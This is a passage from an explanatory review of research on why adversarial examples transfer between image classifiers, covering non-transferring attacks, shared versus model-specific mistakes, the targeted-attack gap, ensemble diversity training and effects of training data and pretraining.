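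A linear case shows why this should prevent transfer. Suppose the source's weights are s + u, where s is the part that all the networks learn and u is private to the source. An ordinary L2 attack moves the image in the direction −(s + u). Averaging the other ten networks largely cancels their private parts, leaving a push of about +s. The combined step is then about −(s + u) + s = −u. This lowers the source's score, but if the private parts are at right angles to s and to each other, it leaves a new network's score unchanged. In a deep network the two gradients change throughout the attack, so the cancellation is only approximate.

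Nakkiran tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 and counted a transfer only if it predicted the chosen class. He then built fixed-target relabelled datasets with both kinds of attack and trained new networks on them:

| Attack | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after training, correct labels | Accuracy after training, next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
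| Non-transferring, L∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The L∞ budget was 8 on the 0–255 scale. The L2 budget was 2.5 on the 0–1 scale, five times the L2 budget that Ilyas and colleagues used. All four attacks fooled the source network on at least 98.6% of images, so dividing by successful attacks instead of all attacks would barely change the transfer rates.

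The 2.5% and 2.8% accuracies are below chance because the networks had learned to predict the next class instead. In the L∞ case, the new network predicted the next class for 75.9% of test images, leaving 24.1% for the other nine classes. If those predictions were spread evenly, 2.7% would fall on the correct class, close to the 2.5% Nakkiran observed. By the same calculation, a network trained on ordinary L∞ examples would reach 6.6%, but it reached 23.7%. The networks thus learned something about the correct classes from ordinary perturbations, but nothing detectable from non-transferring ones.

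### Bugs, features and the trend line

Nakkiran calls his examples bugs, meaning errors of one classifier that don't reflect the data distribution. He concludes that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well". The claim that bugs are abundant is well supported, at least for this budget, since he found one for nearly every image he attacked.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that these examples are bugs and see them as further evidence for their account of transfer. The examples were built not to transfer, and they also did not teach a new model. When the researchers added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of the five architectures, the new point fell on the trend line. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since both hold that ordinary PGD moves useful features and that there are other adversarial examples that don't move them.

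The trend line adds little. The original five points come from five architectures and one dataset, whereas the new point comes from a different dataset, source network and way of computing the attack. The new point also lies far from the others, so it would strongly affect the slope if it was included in the fit. Nakkiran's own four results make a cleaner comparison because the architecture stays the same. Their accuracy on the correct labels rises with the transfer rate, from 2.5% to 2.8%, 23.7% and 33.2%, although the difference between the first two is too small to mean much.

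Nakkiran's results also weaken another part of the reply. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if PGD picked up only a small amount of non-robust information, the new network would mainly follow the robust features and predict the next class. In their experiment, it preferred the correct class by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's L∞ experiment with ordinary PGD, it preferred the next class by 40.4% to 23.7%. Non-robust features can outweigh robust ones, but whether they do depends on the attack and the training.

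### How much follows from the construction

Nakkiran's result was partly inevitable, because the attack explicitly prevents the examples from fooling the ten other networks, and an eleventh trained in the same way is likely to resemble them. The low transfer rate mainly confirms that ten networks are enough to represent what ResNet-18s have in common on this task.

The attack was not explicitly designed to produce examples that fail to teach a new network, so that failure is more informative than the failure to transfer. But fixed targets make it easier to obtain. The attack keeps the other networks' predictions on the original class, which preserves the non-robust features of that class along with the robust ones. In a picture of a dog labeled "frog", nearly every useful feature still points to "dog". A new network can fit the labels by learning to label dogs as frogs, and it might then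 ignore a weak but real signal in the perturbation.

Random targets remove this easy alternative, because the original class no longer predicts the label. When Crawford and colleagues trained a network on non-transferring examples with random targets, it reached 11.3% accuracy, barely above guessing. Ordinary examples gave 62.0%. A network trained on non-transferring examples with fixed targets reached 7.8%, but the random-target result is stronger evidence that the non-transferring perturbations contain almost nothing useful.

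Together, the experiments show that the useful part of an ordinary PGD perturbation lies mostly in what separately trained networks share. A source network could have relied on useful features that the other ten had missed, and a new network would then have learned something from the weaknesses unique to that source.

They don't establish that everything the networks share is useful. In the linear case, the attack cancels all of s, including any flaw the networks share. To find such flaws, a researcher would have to look for perturbations that fool many networks but teach a new one nothing. These would be transferable bugs, and would show that transfer has a source other than useful features.

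### Is "non-robust feature" an empty term?

Nakkiran objects that, under the formal definition, every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart. If so, every data distribution has non-robust features, and finding them would reveal nothing about the data.

One of his artificial tasks illustrates the problem. The images are all white or all black, with pixel values of +1 or −1 and random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel. A tenth of the labels are wrong. The overall brightness of an image is a robust feature, and a linear classifier that uses it withstands any L∞ perturbation up to 0.9. A second feature equals the first when every pixel is within 0.1 of +1 or −1, and has the opposite sign otherwise. The two features are identical on unperturbed images, so they are equally useful. But changing a single pixel by slightly more than 0.1 reverses the second, so it counts as a useful non-robust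 feature, even though black and white images can be classified robustly.

Networks can still be vulnerable on this task. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, which forces the network to change its prediction over very short distances. Networks trained on the same wrong labels might share some of these weak spots, so the task is a natural place to look for transferable bugs.

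Engstrom and colleagues' answer to Goh's mixed features applies here too. The relabelled dataset provides a practical test. A feature passes only if an attack on a trained network changes it, and a new network can learn it from the changed images and use it on ordinary ones. The artificial brightness feature fails because a new network would learn to call white images black.

With this answer, passing the test depends on the networks, the training and the attack as well as the data. That seems acceptable for explaining transfer, since transfer is a relation between trained networks. But it weakens the claim that adversarial examples come from the data, and Nakkiran's objection to the formal definition still holds.

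### Sorting individual examples

The experiments above compare whole datasets, but a single attack can produce both kinds of example. Crawford and colleagues sort them one by one, using their score for transfer to retrained copies of the attacked network. They call examples with scores near zero adversarial bugs. The table gives the share of successful targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1, for three ways of training the attacked network:

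| L∞ attack budget (0–255 scale) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5% |

Attacks on the ordinary network succeed on nearly every image at budgets of both 3 and 8, so many of the same images must yield a bug at the smaller budget and a feature-using example at the larger one. Whether an adversarial example is a bug therefore depends on the perturbation rather than the image. This gives a second reason, besides the overlap threshold in the linear example, why Szegedy and colleagues saw more transfer when they enlarged their perturbations.

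Crawford and colleagues also estimated how large a perturbation must be to move useful features. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the average was 0.013 in L∞ on the 0–1 scale (about 3 levels out of 255) and 0.38 in L2. The original relabelled dataset used an L2 budget of 0.5, only slightly above this average, so some of its images may contain little useful information. For adversarially trained networks, the L∞ average was 0.051 (about 13 levels), which helps explain why bugs persist at larger budgets in the last column.

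Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its weights don't raise the loss much. It cut the share of bugs at budgets of 1, 3 and 5 but left the perturbation needed to move useful features at 0.013. This difference is evidence that the score separates two real mechanisms, even though the score relies on transfer to the copies.

Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-using examples to lie on a continuous spectrum, and the cut-off of 0.1 is a matter of choice. They also warn that some useful information may remain in examples built not to transfer. A more direct check would be to sort a random-target relabelled dataset by score, train a new network on each portion, and see whether accuracy on ordinary images rises steadily with the score. If training on examples with middling scores produced the same accuracy as training on those with high scores, transfer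 to the copies would be a poor guide to how much useful information a perturbation contains.

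## Whether the second model makes the same mistake

A transfer rate measures how often the target model is wrong, but not which wrong class it predicts. That class is a useful test of the shared-feature explanation. If an attack adds non-robust features of cats to a picture of a dog, a target model that uses those features should also predict "cat". If the attack merely damaged the image, there would be no particular reason to expect that prediction.

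Goodfellow and colleagues found that models often agreed on the wrong digit, but with only nine wrong digits possible, some agreement is expected by chance. Liu and colleagues checked for the same effect on ImageNet, where each image has 999 wrong classes. They attacked VGG-16 and, for each pair of their five models, looked at the images that both misclassified. The two models gave the same wrong class for 13% to 40% of these images, depending on the pair. That is far above chance, but the two models still gave different wrong classes for most of the images.

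### Three outcomes

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, studied this in more detail. They started with images that both models classified correctly and kept the adversarial examples that fooled the source model. Each one then has one of three outcomes:

- The target model is not fooled and predicts the correct class.
- It makes the same mistake as the source model.
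- It makes a different mistake, predicting some other wrong class.

The last two shares add up to the transfer rate.

They used three datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and STL-10, which has larger photographs but only 5,000 training images. On Fashion-MNIST they trained fully connected and convolutional networks of two depths. On the other two they trained VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. They trained each architecture three times, twice from the same starting weights and once from different ones. They also used earlier snapshots of the source model as targets, so the source-target pairs ranged from unrelated designs to almost the same network.

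The attacks were a one-step attack and ten-step PGD, each run both without a target class and with a randomly chosen one. The L2 budget was 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on STL-10. Spread evenly, these budgets would change each color value by about 4.6 levels out of 255 in a CIFAR-10 image and about 7.7 in an STL-10 image.

Most transfers were same mistakes. These were most common when the two models belonged to the same architecture family or when the target was a snapshot of the source. Across target models, the share of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the transfer rate. Such a high correlation is unsurprising, because same mistakes make up most of the transfers counted in that rate.

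Even very similar models sometimes made different mistakes. On STL-10, one-step targeted attacks caused different mistakes about 20% of the time between networks with the same architecture and starting weights. They also occurred between the source model and its own snapshots. When Waseda and colleagues enlarged the perturbations on CIFAR-10, models made the same mistake more often, but the share of different mistakes stayed about constant or rose. *Stealing the Invisible* (2024) reports that 27 CIFAR-10 models also gave differing wrong labels to the same adversarial images.

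The counts below are for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images under targeted PGD, with ResNet-18 as the source and VGG-16 as the target. In the second row, the attack used DenseNet-121 as well as ResNet-18.

| Models attacked | Source not fooled | Target not fooled | Different mistake | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 414 | 3,910 | 250 | 426 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 1,988 | 1,954 | 216 | 842 |

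In the first row, 4,586 examples fooled the source model. VGG-16 made the same mistake on 9.3% of them and a different one on 5.5%, so 63% of its errors matched the source's.

Waseda and colleagues expected that attacking two models at once would favour features that many models use, and so reduce different mistakes. The number of different mistakes fell from 250 to 216, but fewer examples fooled the source model, so different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2% of the examples that did. Same mistakes changed more clearly, rising to 28.0% of those examples and to 80% of VGG-16's errors.

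### How much agreement would damage produce?

The chance baseline of 11% for nine wrong classes is too low for untargeted attacks, because classes resemble each other. If a perturbation blurs the details that distinguish a husky from a malamute, two models may both misclassify a husky as a malamute even though the perturbation contains no malamute features.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured how often errors are of this kind among 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred between seven architectures. In 71% of cases, the wrong class was already among the target model's top five predictions for the unperturbed image. Of the examples made from photographs of dogs and their relatives, 85% were misclassified as another class in that group. The PGD budget was very large (38 on the 0–255 scale), but the result still means that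 agreement on a neighbouring class is weak evidence for shared features. A fair baseline would be how often two models agree when ordinary noise or blur causes the error.

Targeted attacks with random target classes largely avoid the problem, so the 63% agreement between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 is better evidence than a similar figure from an untargeted attack would be. Some bias may remain, since an attack that turns a cat into a dog probably transfers more easily than one that turns a cat into a ship.

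Waseda and colleagues also tested a dataset of aircraft photographs with 100 classes, where random agreement would be about 1%. Untargeted attacks often produced the same mistake in both networks, and when the mistakes differed, they tended to be other aircraft from the same manufacturer. When the target class was chosen at random, same mistakes made up only 6.0% to 9.8% of VGG-16's errors on examples made with ResNet-18. That is still several times chance, so the perturbations contained something specific to the target class that both networks responded to, though it was seldom enough to determine VGG-16's output.

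### One image with features of two classes

Shared features explain why two models make the same mistake, but different mistakes need further explanation. Waseda and colleagues propose that a perturbation can contain non-robust features of several classes, and that models weigh these features differently. Suppose a perturbed cat picture gains 2 units of dog features and 1.5 units of frog features. A model that weighs both equally will favour "dog". If another model gives the dog features half as much weight as the frog features, they contribute only 1 unit, and the model will favour "frog".

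They tested whether one perturbation really can contain features of two classes:

1. Take two trained networks, F₁ and F₂, and choose two random target classes for every training image.
2. Run a 100-step attack that minimises L(F₁, x′, t₁) + L(F₂, x′, t₂), pushing F₁ towards the first class and F₂ towards the second with the same perturbation.
3. Make two copies of the resulting dataset. Label one with the classes chosen for F₁ and the other with those chosen for F₂.
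4. Train new networks on each copy and test them on ordinary images with correct labels.

The attack worked surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, it sent a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 to their separate classes on 95.4% of images. For two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, the figure was 92.0%. The new networks then reached the following accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where guessing would give 10%:

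| Networks attacked | Labels used | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Classes chosen for ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Classes chosen for VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Classes chosen for the first | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Classes chosen for the second | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16s | Classes chosen for the first | 63.5% | 68.8% |
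| Two VGG-16s | Classes chosen for the second | 11.0% | 73.1% |

For every pair, at least one new network learned well from each set of labels, so the same images contained useful features of both classes. The results on Fashion-MNIST and STL-10 were also above chance, though some on STL-10 were as low as 18.6%.

Two of the ResNet-18 results are no better than guessing. Unstable training seems a likelier cause than an inability to learn the features that VGG-16 uses. The last two rows make such an inability unlikely, because a ResNet-18 learned well from one set of labels and nothing from the other, though both sets came from attacks on VGG-16s with the same starting weights.

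### Does this explain different mistakes?

The experiment shows that different mistakes can come from features of two classes, but not that they usually do. The attack used the gradients of both networks to add features for each, whereas a transfer attack doesn't aim to push the target model towards a second class. A more direct test would be to collect ordinary adversarial examples on which the two models made different mistakes, label them with the target model's predictions, and check whether a new network trained on them learns anything useful. The comparison would have to account for the original image, because a target model's wrong predictions are not random.

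Even in the two-network attack, something other than the features may cause the networks to give different answers. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples are evidence that each network has weaknesses the other doesn't share. A perturbation could contain features of both dogs and frogs and still depend on such weaknesses to make one network answer "dog" and the other "frog". Waseda and colleagues leave open whether another mechanism causes some of the mistakes.

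The explanation also risks the same circularity as inferring shared features from transfer. Some choice of weights would produce almost any pair of answers, so the explanation needs a separate measure of how each model uses a feature.

In a linear model, the weights provide this measure. Waseda and colleagues take the artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues with 1,000 weak features, each centred on 0.11 times the label. One classifier gives the features weights that rise from 1 to 1,000, and the other uses the same weights in reverse order. Both classify over 99% of clean inputs correctly. If someone reverses the first 500 features, the first classifier is still right on over 90% of inputs, but the second is right on fewer than 10%. Anyone who knew the weights could have predicted this. (The example does depend on perturbing only half the features. An L∞ attack on either classifier would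 shift all of them, and with the same budget would fool both.)

For deep networks, researchers could use directions computed from the data alone, such as the difference between two class averages, which Tramèr and colleagues used. They could add several of these directions to ordinary images, record how much each model's class scores change, and use those changes to predict which class each model will choose for new adversarial examples. If these predictions were more accurate than predictions based only on which classes each model usually confuses, differences in how the models use features would explain why they make different mistakes.

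A simpler explanation also needs to be ruled out. An attack may leave an image almost tied between several wrong classes, so that tiny differences between the two models determine which one each predicts. This would fit the one-step attacks, which often fall short of the chosen class. It fits less well when the models still make different mistakes at larger perturbation budgets, although a perturbation that pushes an image far into one class for the source model may still leave it nearly tied for the target model.

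### The gap between untargeted and targeted attacks

Adversarial examples transfer much less often when the second model must also predict the attacker's chosen class. Liu and colleagues measured untargeted and targeted transfer on 100 images that all five of their ImageNet models classified correctly. Untargeted examples fooled the other models 61% to 95% of the time, whereas targeted ones produced the chosen class 0% to 4% of the time. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on 14% to 33% of images, so general damage to the image explains some of the untargeted transfer, but not most of it.

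The gap is still there with newer models and attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked a ResNet-50 and tested the examples on three newer architectures, using 500 images that every model classified correctly. These are average success rates for plain PGD and for OPS, the strongest of the specialised transfer attacks they tried:

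| Attack | Untargeted, L∞ budget 16 | Targeted, budget 16 | Untargeted, budget 4 | Targeted, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 11.7% | 14.3% | 0.3% |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that untargeted success at a budget of 16 may reflect distortion rather than a shared weakness. But distortion of that size can't fully explain the success, because PGD had the same budget and rarely fooled the other models.

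The gap counts most against the premise that separately trained models learn largely the same non-robust features. It doesn't count against the premises that such features exist and that attacks alter them, because new networks learned the chosen class from the relabelled datasets, which were made with targeted attacks. If the target model had learned the same features and gave them similar weight, it should often predict the chosen class too. The overlap threshold makes the gap somewhat weaker evidence, since a model can move towards a class without predicting it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the chosen class was among the target model's top five predictions up to 11% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

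Part of the gap has a cause unrelated to features. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) suggests that attacks with more precise goals transfer less. Its extreme case is speech recognition, where an attacker who wants a particular five-word transcript is aiming for one of about 10²⁶ possibilities.

Weak attacks are another cause of poor targeted transfer. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that targeted attacks need many more steps than untargeted ones before their transfer stops improving, but researchers had usually stopped at 20 or fewer. The usual loss makes this worse because its slope with respect to the chosen class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability that the source model gives that class. Once p reaches 0.99, the slope is only a hundredth of its largest possible size. Zhao and colleagues raised the score directly, which keeps the slope constant,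 and got much better targeted transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list only ten steps for their attacks on classifiers, so their targeted figures may understate how well targeted attacks can transfer.

Better methods have narrowed the gap considerably. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), a DenseNet-121 predicted the chosen class for 78.8% of targeted examples made on a standard ResNet-50 with an L∞ perturbation limit of 16, and for 44.8% with a limit of 8. For the most resistant of the three target models, the success rates were 23.2% and 2.7%. Using slightly robust source models also usually raises targeted success. When Liu and colleagues attacked four models at once, a fifth model not used in the attack predicted the chosen class 11% to 46% of the time.

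*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks in which a single perturbation had to make a model assign 20 images of one class to a different target class. When only predictions of the target class counted as successes, these perturbations worked as well, or almost as well, on new models as on the ones attacked. A perturbation that works on many images can't rely on the peculiarities of one, which probably pushes the attack towards more general features. When the researchers perturbed a network's internal layers instead of the image, transfer fell sharply. This suggests that networks can respond to the same patterns in images while representing them differently internally.

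These results weaken the case that standard models share few non-robust features. They fit better with the view that a basic attack on one model relies heavily on features, or feature weightings, that other models don't share.

The success of a targeted attack also depends on the target class. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, as the source for attacks on seven classifiers of CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. On average, attacks targeting "bicycle" succeeded 93.6% of the time, but those targeting "road" succeeded only 40.5% of the time. The paper's explanation is that models recognise some classes by robust features, such as colour, which a small perturbation can't easily imitate. But attacks targeting "road" succeeded 93.1% and 87.1% of the time on the two transformers, compared with 14.6% on a ResNet. If the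 explanation is right, the transformers must recognise roads by different features from the ResNet, but nobody has yet tested this without attacking the models.

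## Models made to rely on different features

If shared features cause adversarial examples to transfer, the examples should transfer less often between models that rely on different features. Researchers have tested this prediction by altering the images, the training objective and the choice of training data.

### A task on which attacks don't transfer

Tramèr and colleagues trained two simple models to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The linear model adds up weighted pixels, and the quadratic model adds up weighted products of pairs of pixels. Both were over 98% accurate, and adversarial perturbations with an L2 length of 4 transferred between them at a rate above 60%. The paper calculates this rate using only images that both models first classified correctly and whose perturbed versions fooled the source model.

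Some transfer was inevitable on this task. Shifting each digit towards the average of the other class badly hurt the linear model and also cut the quadratic model's accuracy to 51%. Tramèr and colleagues argue, partly by proof, that any accurate quadratic model of these digits must be vulnerable to this shift.

They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image, allowing negative values. The two pixels have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. If each sign pattern is equally common within its class, any weighted sum of the two pixels averages zero for both digits, so the linear model cannot use them to tell the digits apart. Their product is always negative for a 3 and positive for a 7, so the quadratic model can classify every image from the product alone.

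Models trained on the altered images were still easy to fool, but with different perturbations. The standard gradient attack worked on the linear model, and changing the sign of a central pixel worked on the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, though Tramèr and colleagues give no exact transfer rate to compare with the original 60%. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

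This shows that two models can both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples. Only the data changed, so the loss of transfer can't come from a fixed difference between linear and quadratic models. But the added signal is artificial. It predicts the label perfectly and only one of the models can use it, which is unlikely to happen so neatly in photographs.

### Training an ensemble to have different weaknesses

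Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, tried to separate the weaknesses of ordinary image classifiers. They worked with ensembles, groups of networks that classify an image by averaging their predictions. Their method runs as follows:

1. Train every member of the ensemble on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Pick two training images at random, say a dog and a ship, and one hidden layer.
3. For each member, perturb the dog until that layer responds to it almost as it responds to the ship.
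4. Train all the other members to label the perturbed image "dog".
5. Repeat with new images, changing the layer after each pass through the data.

In symbols, step 3 looks for the image z that minimises

‖ fˡ(z) − fˡ(ship) ‖², with no number in z more than ε away from the dog,

where fˡ is the output of layer l. The result still looks like a dog, but it contains patterns that this member uses to recognise ships. The other members learn to ignore those patterns, which pushes them towards different ones.

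Yang and colleagues attacked an ensemble of three ResNet-20s using untargeted PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.03, about 8 on the 0–255 scale. Only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% with an earlier method that makes the members spread their probability over different wrong classes. With another earlier method, which makes the members' gradients less alike, the rate was still above 80% for one pair of networks.

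Accuracy fell only slightly. The table compares three-member ensembles. For transfer attacks, an image counts as correct only if the ensemble classifies all 30 adversarial versions of it correctly. The researchers generated these versions using separate, ordinarily trained ensembles.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Transfer attacks, budget 0.03 | Direct attack, budget 0.01 | Direct attack, budget 0.03 |
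|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |

A direct attack of ordinary size still defeats the DVERGE ensemble almost completely. Its members therefore still have weaknesses, but they share few of them. They all have the same architecture, so architectural differences can't explain the low transfer between them.

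However, the low transfer rate is partly by design, as it was for Nakkiran's non-transferring examples, because step 4 trains each member to resist adversarial examples made on the others. Yang and colleagues themselves compare the relation between their diversity measure and the transfer rate to that between training loss and accuracy. The more informative result is that the networks learned to resist these examples while losing so little accuracy. CIFAR-10 seems to contain several sets of fragile patterns, each good enough to classify its images.

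### Different features or sturdier networks?

Transfer would also fall if DVERGE just made each model in the ensemble harder to fool, for example by making it rely more on robust features. Training on perturbed images could easily do this.

Comparing hidden layers helps separate the two explanations. When Yang and colleagues always used an early layer in step 3, each member became noticeably more robust to attacks on itself. When they used a late layer, the members were less robust, but attacks transferred between them less often. If robustness alone explained the fall in transfer, attacks should have transferred less often between the more robust members. Both effects seem to be real, and choosing the layer at random combines them.

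The separation can also fail. In an ensemble of five trained with a larger perturbation limit, 79% of examples made on one member fooled another, and 48% transferred in the opposite direction, although transfer between most other pairs fell. The researchers do not explain this. One possible explanation is that there are too few distinct useful features, so two members pushed away from the rest end up relying on the same ones.

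Another result suggests that DVERGE moves networks towards features that other networks can also learn. When the attacker trained separate DVERGE ensembles and used them as source models, the three-member ensemble's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 23.8%. If the ensemble's remaining weaknesses were all unique to it, copying the training method should have helped the attacker much less. But DVERGE also makes networks somewhat more robust, and slightly robust source models may produce better transfer attacks for other reasons.

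A better control would be an ensemble adversarially trained with a small training budget, chosen so that its members are as hard to attack directly as DVERGE's. If attacks transferred much more often between these members than between DVERGE's, robustness couldn't fully explain DVERGE's low transfer. Another control would be to compute the perturbed images on a network outside the ensemble, so that the members train on similar perturbations without any pressure to differ. To test whether the members' separate weaknesses are useful features, researchers could build a relabelled adversarial dataset from each member and train new networks on it.

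### Separating features without adversarial examples

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on MNIST without perturbed images and penalised them when a linear formula could predict one network's hidden features from the other's. The penalty is essentially −log(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation that the best such formula explains, so it grows without limit as R² approaches 1. For an example pair, with each network's features compressed to a single number, the penalty lowered R² from 0.991 to 0.605.

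Attacks then transferred considerably less often, meaning that a smaller share of the examples that fooled the source network also fooled the other. Average accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and fell from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones. Transfer fell by less at larger attack budgets. This follows from the overlap threshold, though Wiedeman and Wang suggest that large perturbations may simply take the images outside the range of normal data.

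As a comparison, they also pushed the networks' weights apart instead of their features. Transfer didn't change with the distance between the weights, and the hidden features stayed strongly correlated. Different weights alone are therefore not enough to prevent transfer.

The penalty comes closer than DVERGE to changing the supposed cause and then measuring the effect, because its definition doesn't involve an attack. But it applies equally to robust and non-robust features, and two networks could still use the same pattern if they encoded it in ways that aren't linearly related. Changing a network's features also changes its gradients, so neither method shows that features affect transfer independently of gradients. Wiedeman and Wang also found that networks trained with the penalty and then with a simplified version of DVERGE had lower transfer rates than networks trained with only the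 simplified DVERGE.

### Changing the training data

These methods force networks to rely on different features, so they can't show how much ordinary networks' features overlap or how much of the transfer between those networks depends on the overlap. Changing the training data while keeping the training method the same is a better way to study both questions.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, tested transfer between networks that recognise activities such as walking from motion sensors. Untargeted attacks transferred well between networks trained on different people, but targeted ones failed. Between two separately collected datasets, untargeted attacks succeeded at most 40% of the time in one case and 82% in another. Transfer also depended on sensor position. The best attack on a wrist-sensor network fooled a chest-sensor network over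 90% of the time, whereas the best attack on the chest-sensor network fooled an ankle-sensor network only about 40% of the time.

These figures are hard to interpret. In both sensor pairs, each network correctly classified less than 24% of the other's unperturbed data, so the two networks were hardly doing the same task. The success score is also calculated over all samples, so it doesn't separate transfer from ordinary mistakes.

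Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, controlled the data much better. They randomly split each of three medical image collections into equal halves with no patients in common. They trained the target model on one half and the source model on either the same half or the other. The attack budget was small, about 2.6 levels on the 0–255 scale.

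They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased image than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value under attack means stronger transfer.

| Source model | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same half | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
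| Same architecture, other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same half | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Perturbations with randomly shuffled pixels left the AUC almost unchanged at this budget, so general image damage explains little of the drop. When the source and target had the same architecture but no training images in common, about 70% of the drop remained for eye photographs and X-rays, and 43% for tissue images. If shared features explain transfer, much of it should remain in this setting, because both halves of the training data come from the same distribution.

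The transfer that disappeared is harder for the shared-features explanation to account for. Two networks trained on the same images may learn the same accidental patterns, which predict the label in that sample but not in new data. By definition these aren't useful features, so transfer through them would be an example of the transferable bugs that the relabelling experiments did not rule out. A possibility less damaging to the explanation is that each half of the data makes some real features easier to learn, so networks trained on different halves weigh them differently. Training a new network on relabelled examples that transfer only between networks trained on the same half would help to decide between these possibilities.

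Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied the share of training data that two models had in common, in steps from 0% to 100%, while keeping the size of the training sets constant. They also varied how many classes the models shared. They measured an attack's success by how much the target model's accuracy fell. The correlation between this fall and the share of common training data was 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 0.82 on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 100 classes, but only 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST and −0.43 on CIFAR-10.

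Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the negative result. Some of the difference might come from the number of training images per class, which is 500 in CIFAR-100 and 5,000 in CIFAR-10. With fewer images per class, separate samples may lead networks to more dissimilar features. That would explain a weak correlation on CIFAR-10 but not a negative one. The L∞ budget of 0.3 was also almost ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that size, a small overlap in features may be enough for transfer.

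*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) trained source and target models on the same two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, using images found through either Bing or Google. Changing the search engine had a modest effect that varied by task, whereas changing the architecture made most attacks fail. But the study fine-tuned existing architectures, and if those networks started from the same pretraining, they may have shared many features before fine-tuning.

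### Giving models more in common

Bortsova and colleagues directly tested the effect of pretraining. They started some networks from weights pretrained on ImageNet and others from random weights, then trained all of them on the same medical images. The results below are for source and target models with different architectures, so they can't have started from identical weights.

| Target model | Source model | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue images |
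|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pretrained | Random start | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Random start | Random start | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random start | Pretrained | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On eye photographs, the pretrained target model had an AUC of 0.94 without an attack. Attacks from another pretrained model cut this to 0.24, while attacks from a randomly initialized model cut it only to 0.86. Pretraining thus made the target vulnerable specifically to attacks from models that were also pretrained, as the shared-feature explanation predicts. Nobody trained these networks to resist or resemble each other, so this result is also better evidence about ordinary models than DVERGE provides.

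Networks can share features even when they have no classes in common. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?* (2021) used source and target models trained on separate sets of ImageNet classes. Attacks that pushed images towards "train" in the source model's internal features made the target models predict "large vehicle" 44.8% of the time on average. Attacks towards "boat" produced that prediction only 6.3% of the time, although they caused errors of some kind 48.0% of the time, compared with 60.8% for attacks towards "train". The perturbations therefore contained something specific to trains that the target models associated with large vehicles.

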